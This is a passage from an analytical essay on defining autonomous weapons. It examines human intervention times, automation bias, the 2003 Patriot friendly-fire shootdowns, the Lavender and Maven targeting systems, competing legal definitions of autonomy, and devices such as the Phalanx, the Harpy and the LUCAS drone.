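The 8 seconds in the example are invented. The largest body of real measurements comes from cars. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies of drivers taking back control. Liang and colleagues report that the average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses this data, explains that each value is the mean for one experimental condition. Individual drivers' times must therefore vary even more.

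Drivers seem to take over faster outside the simulator. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, with average take-over times of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. Many of these drivers were presumably test drivers paid to watch the road, so they are a better model for an alert weapon operator than for a bored one.

Surroundings also affect how long a person needs. In one simulator experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added only about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in either condition. In another experiment, young drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds and old drivers who were reading took 4.33. If the effect of traffic carries over to supervising robots, a supervisor will need longer when her camera shows a crowded street.

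The slowest responses matter most for a veto, and a minority of drivers take far longer than average to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites an earlier study in which drivers who were in no immediate danger took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. That study recommended that researchers publish the whole distribution. A ten-second window is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis, but would still have been too short for the slowest of those drivers.

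Giving people more time to intervene also has drawbacks. They respond more slowly when they have longer, and drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that take-overs improve once the window exceeds the time the driver needs, but get worse when it is far too long. They propose setting the window to the predicted take-over time plus a buffer. A patrol robot could similarly adjust its countdown to how busy its supervisor is, but a missile defence system can't, because the time available depends on how soon the missile will hit.

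These driving experiments probably underestimate how long it takes to supervise a weapon. The car sounds an alarm when it needs help, but a drone that has mistaken a replica for a real rifle can't warn its supervisor of an error it hasn't detected. Drivers can also often brake first and work out the problem afterwards, but a supervisor has no equally safe choice if the person on her screen may be about to kill someone. The driving figures give a reasonable idea of how long it takes to notice an alarm and start to act, but not of how long it takes to judge whether a stranger is dangerous.

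In a study published in *Police Quarterly* in 2011, J. Pete Blair and colleagues had officers aim at a volunteer who held a gun but wasn't pointing it at them. The volunteer could surrender or shoot. Volunteers who shot took about 0.38 seconds, and the officers took about 0.39 seconds to fire. The officers were already aiming and knew which movement to look for, so four tenths of a second is close to the minimum for any human response. A supervisor who has to interpret a video and send a command over a radio link will need much longer.

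### Identifying aircraft with advice from a machine

A person can respond in time and still make the wrong decision because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice more than its reliability justifies.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of either 10 or 7 seconds and with some or all of the aircraft's identifying features hidden. In most of these rounds, they then got a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still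 in training.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how persuasive the advice was, since anyone whose first answer already matched it had no reason to switch. With AI advice, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and their switching also depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that slight familiarity makes people overconfident in the technology.

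The experiment is large and its setting is close to air defence, but it is limited as evidence about a veto. The harder rounds had both less time and worse pictures, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from losing three seconds. Switching wasn't always a mistake either, because some of the advice was right. Most importantly, participants could barely tell the aircraft apart, so they had little reason to defend their first answer. In five practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, they got only 2.65 right on average, when guessing would have given 2.5.

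Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this job and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently. The practice scores make it hard to accept that trained crews would behave the same way. On the other hand, the participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. An operator whose screen already labels the aircraft as hostile doesn't form an independent opinion first, so the label might influence her more.

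### The Patriot crews of 2003

Trained Patriot crews faced this situation in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes its manufacturer, Raytheon, describing "automated operations" with a human override, or veto.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. These were two of the 11 Patriot launches that Breaking Defense counts in the war. The Army Research Laboratory called the 18% friendly-fire rate unacceptable, although with so few launches, one fewer accident would have roughly halved it.

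The crew in the Tornado case had about sixty seconds to intervene, according to flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a blog post and so a weak source. If that is roughly right, they had more than twice as long as the slowest driver in the study above, and easily long enough to prevent a launch.

The American troops lacked a good reason to intervene, because the Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. According to a British defence ministry report described by The Register (2004), the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology to make decisions, and didn't have equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. MIT Technology Review recounts that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot batteries more widely had little or no contact with the radar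 planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could have told them to hold fire.

So the veto was usable if the operator only had to be able to stop the machine, but not if they had to understand what it was about to hit. Another minute wouldn't have helped, because the information they needed was on someone else's screen. The formula T ≤ W can hide this, since it implies that enough time always brings understanding. If the operator can't get the relevant facts at all, the time needed to understand is effectively infinite.

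Investigators have blamed different things for the accidents. The Defense Science Board said the operating procedure was largely automatic and operators "were trained to trust the system's software", which it thought necessary against heavy missile attacks. A crew under such an attack may die if it stops to check, but trusting the software is dangerous when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* points out that the crews did what they had been trained to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops its software.

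The proposed remedies fit these different diagnoses. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended better communications and manual operation, in which the crew must approve a launch rather than veto it. The Army Research Laboratory wanted more effective operator control and a fresh look at how much expertise a crew needs. None of these remedies gives the crew more time to intervene. Expertise and better communications shorten the time the crew needs to understand the situation, and manual operation prevents the system from firing unless the crew acts.

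These are only two accidents, and nobody can test whether a better crew would have prevented them. But unlike the laboratory experiments, they involved real weapons and trained soldiers, so they are good evidence that having time to press a button isn't enough.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known reports of hurried approval concern Lavender, an Israeli system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and the list reportedly reached 37,000 names. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the details in April 2024. In his account, excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one intelligence source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

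Abraham's unnamed sources also said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate at identifying militants, according to Fortune (2024), which couldn't verify their claims. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports the Israeli army's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to check that each target meets the legal definitions. Both may be telling the truth, since the army was describing its rules and the sources were describing what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts at least partly compatible.

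If the reports are accurate, the reviews were short because of how many people the army wanted to strike and how much effort it thought each decision deserved, not because of the weapon's speed. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours. A team of twenty analysts, which an army at war can assemble, could finish them in less than eight weeks of eight-hour days. The sources said they spent only seconds on each name because the list was so long and most of the people on it were of little importance.

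Confirming that a target was male, the reported check, was also nearly useless against the most likely mistake, which was marking a man who wasn't a militant. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it weren't militants. The check would catch a woman whom the system had linked to a man's phone, but not a man it had wrongly marked, however long the reviewer spent confirming his sex.

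Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* stresses that the software ranked people and officers authorised the strikes. The case is relevant to armed machines because a person could give the same 20-second approval before a drone fires by itself. The evidence comes from the testimony of a few people, and we don't know how long a typical review took.

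### The pace of the war in Iran

The numbers for Iran are public but harder to interpret. The American military used the Maven Smart System there. This software, which grew out of Project Maven, combines intelligence from many sources, suggests weapons for each target and lets the user order the strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the software. The Washington Institute gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

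A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have chosen some of the targets long before the war. The amount of human work per target would be more informative. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by 2022 an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the output was equal, each target got one hundredth as much labour as in 2003.

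CSIS argues that this needn't reduce the quality of decisions. Its best evidence is a remark by Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts have more time to think about it. That is plausible, but Cukor's own figures suggest a limit. Three per cent of 2,000 people's time is equivalent to 60 people analysing full-time, three times the size of the entire new team. The percentages were surely rough, and software may make each analyst better. Still, the time saved improves decisions only if commanders use some of it for checking, and they could instead use all of it for more targets.

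Some accounts suggest they do the latter. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that adding large language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. She describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea of why the software had flagged each target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Neither says how many seconds operators had to review each target in the Iran strikes.

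Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported in March. His statement is compatible with everything Manson and Feldstein describe, because the targeter who clicks "accept" is also making a decision. Witnesses made the same point to Congress in September when they said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

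### Why approval can become empty

Even when a machine waits for approval, other people and events impose a deadline on its operator. The target may drive away, the commander may want a certain number of strikes by evening, and forty more proposals may be waiting. The operator can accept a proposal with one click, but if she refuses, she may have to explain to a superior why she let a target go. If the last fifty proposals looked fine, it's natural to assume that the next one will too.

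None of this requires AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew within range of enemy aircraft, although *Machine Failing* includes the shootdown among its cases of flawed software development. AI increases the number of proposals people must review. A crew overwhelmed by one approaching aircraft at least knows that the decision is important, but someone reviewing the four-hundredth proposal of the day can easily forget that.

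The intervention-time test needs a small change to cover systems that need a person's approval before they act. The operator must have enough time to understand a proposal and refuse it before she has to answer, whether the target or her superior sets the deadline. A drone whose operator has only two seconds to answer would fail this test and count as autonomous, even though it never fires without her approval.

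The time allowed for review does not by itself show whether a person's approval prevents mistakes, as the Patriot crews found. A better measure is whether the reviewer rejects wrong proposals more often than right ones. An army could test this during exercises by planting known errors among the proposed targets. If an officer rejects 2% of both the correct targets and the planted errors, her approval only adds delay. If she rejects 2% of the correct targets but 60% of the errors, she is preventing most of the mistakes. The army could then cut her review time from a minute to thirty seconds, and then to ten, to see how the share of errors she catches changes.

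Exercises can only include errors that somebody has thought of. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing procedures can repeat those mistakes faster. Checking the results of real strikes would at least show which wrong targets reviewers keep approving and whether giving them more time makes a difference.

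## Adapting to changing conditions

A landmine explodes without human input and too fast for anyone to stop it, so every mine would count as an autonomous weapon if the time-based definition had no other condition. The definition excludes mines because it also requires a device to adapt its reactions to changing conditions. A mine reacts the same way whether a soldier steps on it during a war or a farmer does ten years later. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Boulanin 2016), expresses a mine's behaviour as a single rule: if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms, detonate.

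"Adapt" is a vague word, since even a thermostat adapts to changes in temperature. War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man* criticizes the use of "autonomy" to mean "everything from a thermostat to an advanced mobile robot". A definition that requires adaptation has the same problem unless it specifies how much adaptation is enough.

### Four grades of adaptation

A device with a fixed trigger, such as a mine, has one response to one kind of stimulus. It either responds or does nothing.

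A device with feedback control repeatedly measures how far it is from a goal and acts to reduce the gap. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which Gubrud (2015) discusses in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If the ship turned, the torpedo turned too. Nobody could have drawn its path in advance, but it always steered towards the noise.

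Some devices choose among pre-set responses according to fixed rules. For example, a patrol robot might give a spoken warning when someone climbs a fence, use pepper spray if the person comes within five metres, and fire a Taser if its camera detects a knife. Such a device may also have a memory, like Boulanin's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the floor, which helps it keep track of areas its sensors can't currently see. The programmers of a device with a memory could still list all its responses.

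Designers can't write out every response in advance for a device that plans or learns. A planning system has a model of how the world works, a way of scoring outcomes, and a method of searching for actions that score well. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, works out the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target in this way. Gubrud describes a manufacturer's video in which the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile reroutes around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack and plans a final approach that defeats the ship's defences. A learning system changes its own rules in response to data. For example, a patrol robot might learn to switch on its lights before speaking because trespassers then left sooner, even though nobody had written that rule.

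One device can have different grades for different tasks. The Meteor plans its route, but its target is predetermined. The patrol robot can't plan, but it chooses whom to use force on and how much to use. Since the definition concerns the use of force, the adaptation condition should apply to how the device chooses whom to attack, when, and how hard. The torpedo is a harder case because its steering may also determine which ship it hits.

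### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Engineers and officials often classify machines as automatic, automated or autonomous. According to Boulanin, an automatic machine, such as a robotic arm in a factory, follows a predefined procedure and can't cope with uncertainty in its surroundings. Automated and autonomous machines can both cope with some variation, and experts disagree about what separates them. NATO's glossary distinguishes them by predictability. An automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous one pursues goals by a course of action that is "optimal but potentially unpredictable".

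Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compare NATO's definition with eleven other official ones and propose a less demanding standard for autonomy than NATO's. They describe a machine by its internal states and the transition rules that determine when it moves between them. A thermostat's states are "heating on" and "heating off", and one rule might be to switch the heating on below 19 degrees. Taddeo and Blanchard call a machine autonomous if it can change its own states without another agent's direct intervention. It is also adaptive if it can change its rules, as a thermostat would if it learned that the house is empty on weekdays and lowered the threshold to 16.

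On their account, a machine that only follows rules can therefore be autonomous, but a mine can't, because it has no goal and merely reacts to a footstep. An ordinary thermostat also seems to qualify as autonomous, which was the objection raised in War on the Rocks.

Taddeo and Blanchard criticise the American and Red Cross definitions for leaving out adaptation, because adaptation makes AI-based weapons harder to predict and control. But under their own definition, an autonomous weapon only "may" be able to change its rules, so a weapon that can't still counts. That seems right to me, but it means adaptation doesn't help decide which weapons are autonomous.

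ICRC (2016) reports that many experts see no clear technical difference between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and that both raise the same core legal and ethical questions. But the distinction can be politically convenient. Norway said in 2017 that some highly automatic weapons already in use were not fully autonomous because they operated within tight limits of space and time. Such limits on how people use a weapon are a good reason to worry less about it, but they don't describe how the machine responds.

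Lintvedt and Sandvik, in *Robots*, quote the 2021 definition of autonomy from ISO 8373, the standard vocabulary of robotics. A machine has autonomy under this definition if it can do its job by relying on its "current state and sensing" without a person stepping in. A factory arm that repeats the same movement without sensing anything would not meet this definition, but a machine doesn't need to plan or learn to meet it. Even a mine arguably does, because it does what its maker intended when it senses pressure. ISO excludes mines by defining a robot as a mechanism that moves around, handles things or positions them.

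### Definitions that require learning

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of war, once used a much stricter definition. Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, describes autonomous weapons as armed systems capable of "learning and adapting" their functioning as their surroundings change, and of making firing decisions on their own. She took part of this wording from a 2011 Red Cross report. Sassóli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, quotes a nearly identical definition with "learn or adapt". A homing torpedo adapts its course but doesn't learn, so it might meet the definition with "or" but not the one with "and".

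The ICRC soon stopped using this test. Neither the critical functions it adopted in 2014 nor its current definition includes adaptation. Sinclair's wording is closer to the older test, because a device needs at least some memory of past events to adjust its later reactions as well as its present one.

France argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon would most likely have to learn in order to comply with the law, because programmers can't foresee every situation in a military operation, particularly in a city. It added that no such weapon existed. Roff's later research also suggests that a definition requiring learning would have covered very few weapons at the time. According to Conn, Roff's database contains scores for 284 weapon systems on moving by themselves, identifying targets, and a group of abilities that included setting goals and planning. Most "smart" weapons did well on movement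 and target identification, but few if any could set goals or plan. Roff expected this to change because militaries wanted to give weapons more tasks, and vaguer ones.

China's 2018 definition is the most demanding. It lists five features:

- lethality;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
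- indiscriminate killing and maiming;
- "evolution", meaning that the device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Lawfare called China's definition very narrow, with many exclusions. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, examines the definition's features and finds that the ban China endorsed on such weapons would restrict it little. Any weapon with an override is exempt, including the Phalanx gun. States are unlikely to build weapons they can't switch off, and the law already forbids indiscriminate ones.

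China's "impossibility for termination" criterion resembles the time condition but is much stricter. A weapon with an off switch does not meet it, even if the operator could never reach the switch in time.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five features but used them to identify "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. China would prohibit weapons that had all five. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. This is an improvement, because China can now call a weapon autonomous without proposing to ban it. But a weapon with an off switch, even a useless one, would still escape the ban if it had the other four features. China also asked for more specific criteria for "evolution", which suggests that it didn't have a test for it either.

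### Definitions that ignore how the machine works

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, is concerned with systems that can use lethal force without a person directly involved in selecting the target or authorising the attack. It makes no difference to him whether the machine follows a simple rule or learns. Gubrud takes a similar approach, which he calls "autonomy without mystery". He counts any system that operates without further human intervention as autonomous, even if it is doing exactly what its user wanted, which he says just means it "hasn't malfunctioned (yet)".

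Gubrud was reacting to the Pentagon's decision to classify the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as semi-autonomous, which exempted it from the senior review that the 2012 directive required for autonomous weapons. The missile has the highest grade of adaptation because it plans its own route and attack, but this didn't affect its classification, which under the directive depends on whether a person has selected the target.

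Both definitions, read literally, also cover landmines. Gubrud suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons could exclude mines by name, because other treaties already address them. He compares exempting old weapons in general to a rule that allows no guns "except for antiques".

The table shows how much adaptation each definition requires, on my reading of its wording.

| Definition | Least adaptive machine that can qualify |
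|---|---|
| Asaro | fixed trigger |
| Gubrud | fixed trigger, with mines excluded by name |
| ISO 8373 | fixed trigger, if the device is a robot |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | feedback control |
| NATO | planning |
| Roff | learning |
| China, 2018 | learning that exceeds human expectations |

Just Security identifies two sensible places to draw the line for autonomy. One definition includes simple weapons, such as the Harpy, that attack targets no person has specifically chosen, while the other requires a higher degree of reasoning. It notes that the broader definition is clearer. However, broad definitions also include weapons that militaries have used for decades. The guest in ChinaTalk's March 2026 interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, says this makes it hard to discuss what AI shouldn't do without also including existing weapons that are more accurate than their predecessors.

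Crootof's definition in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) is a compromise. It requires a weapon to act on "conclusions derived from gathered information", which plausibly excludes a pressure plate without requiring the weapon to learn. However, a lawyer could argue about whether a mine that ignores light animals has drawn a conclusion.

### Whether adaptation makes a weapon more dangerous

The best argument for the condition is that adaptive machines are harder to test. Testers can try each of the patrol robot's three responses and check which situations trigger them. A planning weapon with five options at each of ten steps could produce 5¹⁰ sequences, almost ten million. Running one per second would take 113 days for a single starting situation. Testers can therefore run only a sample, which may not include the sequence that kills the wrong person. The officer who launches the weapon can't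 foresee every sequence either.

Adaptation is different from unpredictability. Boulanin points out that a planning system may still be predictable, and that designers can make a simple machine less predictable by adding random choices. For example, a vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle is less predictable, but it hasn't adapted.

ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* says that more complex environments and tasks create a greater need for direct human control. A mine is about as simple as a weapon can be, but its user cannot foresee who its victims will be. A missile that plans its own route to a lone warship in the open ocean is far more complicated, yet its user has a good idea of what it will hit.

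Excluding mines is controversial, partly because it makes little difference to the victim how many other responses the weapon had. According to a text in the ICRC's online casebook, landmines and fully autonomous weapons "share essential elements of DNA", because both respond with force to a signal, such as the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor.

Requiring a weapon to adapt before it counts as autonomous could reward bad design. Suppose one sentry gun fires straight ahead whenever something warm crosses a line, while another first gives a spoken warning and fires only if the person keeps coming. Only the second gun would count as autonomous, because its response depends on what the person does after the warning. A law that regulated only autonomous weapons would exempt the first gun, making the more dangerous weapon easier to sell.

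A defender of the adaptation condition could reply that existing law can deal with a fixed trigger because it is easy to understand. That is true of landmines, which have their own treaties, but perhaps not of a new device that nobody foresaw when writing those treaties. Gubrud's approach is safer because a treaty that excludes mines by name and covers everything else would cover the new device, while an adaptation condition would leave it out.

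Manufacturers can also argue that their product isn't autonomous because it only follows rules and doesn't adapt. In one sense this is always true, because, as Boulanin notes, control systems do only what their programming makes them do, however complex that programming is. Even a neural network that has finished learning is a fixed set of calculations. It doesn't fit neatly into either of NATO's categories, because it follows predetermined rules but its engineers may be unable to explain its calculations or predict the result.

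A regulator could avoid this argument by looking at behaviour instead of code. It could require the manufacturer to list every response the machine can give and the situations that trigger each one, and then test the machine against the list. If the manufacturer couldn't produce the list, or the machine did something that wasn't on it, the regulator would treat the machine as one that plans or learns, even if it was marketed as "automated".

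Adaptation seems more useful for deciding how much testing a weapon needs than whether it is autonomous. In 2019, the GGE listed "self-adaption" among the possible characteristics of these weapons, but the main sentence of paragraph 25 doesn't mention it. The time-based definition could likewise drop the adaptation condition and exclude mines by name. If it keeps the condition, anything beyond a fixed trigger should satisfy it, because a stricter requirement would exempt the patrol robot with the Taser.

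### Devices that keep learning after approval

A missile that plans its own route may take a different one each time, but the program that picks the route is the one its testers examined. If a device learns while in use, the program itself changes. Taddeo and Blanchard quote a 2017 warning from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research that such a system is "constantly changing" and is no longer the one that people verified. Approval of the original device, including any legal review, may then be a poor guide to the device in use.

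Lintvedt and Sandvik mention a harmless example, the robot dog Aibo, which adapts to its owner and develops a "personality" from the data it gathers. Two of these dogs can leave the factory identical and behave differently a year later. The same would happen if a police department approved one patrol robot and sent twenty copies to different districts, where each continued to learn. A robot that had learned that people who run are usually trespassers might use its Taser on a jogger, and the original test report would not reveal the problem.

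This also makes the robot harder to supervise. An officer who has watched it for six months has a sense of what it will do next, which helps her intervene quickly. If its behaviour has since changed, her experience may mislead her, and she will need longer to intervene than the department measured before deployment.

The simplest solution is to freeze the learning algorithm at the end of training. Boulanin warns that a system that keeps learning may learn something its designers didn't intend. A frozen robot stays the same as the one the department tested, but it can't improve on the job, and anyone who finds a way to fool it can keep using it until the next update. A compromise is to collect data from all twenty robots, train a new version away from the street, test it, and install it on every robot. The department would have to decide how much testing each update needs, since repeating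 every test would be slow but a small change can have unexpected effects.

Even after a neural network is frozen, it is hard to know what it has learned or how it will react to something very different from its training data. In one study that Boulanin cites, software that correctly recognised a picture of a lion could mislabel it as a library after a change too small for people to notice. But if testers find such an error in a frozen system, they can correct it in every copy, whereas they would have to look for it in each of the twenty robots if all had continued to learn separately.

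## Which existing devices count as autonomous

About a dozen real devices are enough to show where the definitions agree and disagree. With the corrections suggested so far, the time-based definition counts a device as autonomous if it does more than react to a fixed trigger, no person chose the specific target, and nobody could have stopped the shot in time. If the machine proposes the target, a person's approval counts as choosing it only if they had time to refuse.

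### Mines, guns and radar hunters

A landmine has a fixed trigger, so it isn't autonomous under the time-based definition, and Directive 3000.09 exempts mines by name. Paragraph 25 is less clear about mines. A lawyer could argue that a weight threshold is a crude target profile and that a mine therefore identifies and selects its victim, but states have little reason to make this argument because mines already have their own rules.

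When the Phalanx, the American close-in gun, is in automatic mode, its computer also decides which incoming object is most dangerous and when to stop firing. The crew can still hold fire. If the gun starts shooting at a missile 1.5 kilometres away that is flying at 300 metres per second, the missile is five seconds from impact. The ship's other radars may have detected it at 25 kilometres, which gives the crew about 80 seconds to decide whether the gun should be in automatic mode, but stopping a burst aimed at the wrong target is a separate decision.

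The Phalanx gun sometimes aims at the wrong target. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, locked onto the chaff and fired, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. *Jarrett*'s crew could have switched the gun off, but a burst lasts only a second or two.

The US Army uses a land version, called C-RAM, against rockets and mortar bombs. A mortar bomb fired from four kilometres away is in the air for nearly half a minute, so the crew has somewhat more time to respond than a ship's crew. It also has more to check, because friendly helicopters may be flying over the base. The crew can keep the gun on hold and approve each engagement, instead of only being able to veto it.

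In automatic mode, the gun is autonomous under all three definitions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive still covers weapons that a person can override. But guns that fire at objects, not people, to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

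The Harpy, a munition that seeks out and attacks radars, is also autonomous under all three definitions. Its maker sells it as a "fire and forget" weapon, so the operator's part ends at launch. The munition may then circle for hours, but it still meets the time condition because no command can reach it. It also meets paragraph 25's requirement of loss of life, since people operate radars.

### Drones that lose their link

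Small attack drones in Ukraine usually need a video link to their pilot, and jamming often cuts that link in the last few hundred metres before the target. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software that can steer the drone the rest of the way. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it. The software then tracks the vehicle's image and steers towards it, even if the link is lost.

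A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. While the link holds, the pilot can use most of that time to break off the attack. Once the link fails, the pilot has no time to intervene, whatever the drone's speed. If a definition required human input in the last moments of an attack, the drone would become autonomous as soon as its link was jammed. Under the repaired definition, the directive and paragraph 25, the drone is still not autonomous, because a person chose the target vehicle.

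The American company Shield AI ships "AI pilots" for drones to Ukraine by the hundred. Its president, Brandon Tseng, compares them to a cruise missile in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* (Newdick, 2026). A person decides to launch, and the software makes sure "that decision gets fulfilled". Each AI pilot costs about $1,000 and goes into an $8,000 drone with a range of about 62 miles. Tseng says that ten out of ten such drones now hit their targets, up from one in ten before. His company sells the software, and his figure doesn't include how often the drones hit something other than what the human pilot had marked.

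Whether a drone that follows a target marked by its pilot counts as autonomous depends partly on what it does when it loses that target. Suppose the pilot marks a truck, the truck drives behind some trees, and a similar truck comes out on the other side. If the software locks onto the second truck, no person chose it. This is a malfunction if the drone was designed to follow only the marked truck, but a drone designed to search for a new target whenever it loses the old one is selecting targets by itself. Public descriptions of these drones rarely explain what happens after a lost lock.

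### LUCAS, the American one-way drone

LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is a propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead and destroys itself in the attack. The company SpektreWorks copied it from Iran's Shahed-136. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran* (Simkins, 2026) reports that American forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran. Each drone costs about $35,000, compared with $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

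The LUCAS drone flies itself, which is what a roboticist means by autonomy, but as far as anyone has said in public, people choose what it hits. American officials and former officials can therefore both be right when they describe it in ways that seem to conflict. CENTCOM (2025), the military headquarters for the Middle East, announced that the drones "are designed to operate autonomously". Lauren Kahn, who helped to write the 2023 directive, told The Washington Times (2026) that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system", though it has autonomous capabilities "at certain elements".

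The newspaper adds that LUCAS can complete its route when jammed and carry out a strike without human oversight. Kahn replies that this is a narrow anti-jamming function. That is convincing for a drone sent to the coordinates of a particular building, since a cruise missile does the same, but it would not be for a drone sent to look for launchers in a valley. When senators asked Major General Steve Marks, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, how LUCAS uses AI, he said he could answer only in a classified setting. Senator Mark Kelly wanted a clear answer before the military bought many more.

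LUCAS's hardware alone doesn't establish whether the drone is autonomous. Pictures show two configurations, and some of the drones have what looks like a swivelling camera on the nose and a satellite link on the back. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who pushed for the program, told Altman (2026), in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*, that the missions LUCAS can fly are "a software question as much as a hardware question". He saw no reason in principle why it couldn't hit moving targets, but said he didn't know how the military had used it in Iran.

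How long a person has to intervene after launching a LUCAS drone depends on whether it has a satellite link. Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first United States Armed Forces deploy LUCAS one-way attack drones* gives a range of 822 kilometres, a cruising speed of 137 kilometres per hour and an endurance of up to six hours. With a working link, an operator could in principle call the drone off for nearly the whole flight. At cruising speed the drone covers 38 metres per second, so if noticing a problem and sending the command takes 8 seconds, the last chance to intervene comes about 300 metres from the target. Without a link, the last chance is at launch, which may be six hours before the drone arrives.

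These figures may describe a similar target drone, the FLM 136, rather than LUCAS. When Parsch compiled *SpektreWorks LUCAS* (2025), SpektreWorks had published some data for the FLM 136 but no detailed specifications for LUCAS.

The next version of the LUCAS drone will be harder to classify, because the Pentagon has chosen Shield AI's Hivemind software to let groups of the drones coordinate, avoid defences and change their plans in flight. Newdick reports that flight tests were to start in July 2026, followed in the fall by a demonstration of one operator directing a swarm. He also writes that the LUCAS drones used against Iran had no AI pilot, so The Washington Times was presumably referring to a simpler kind of AI.

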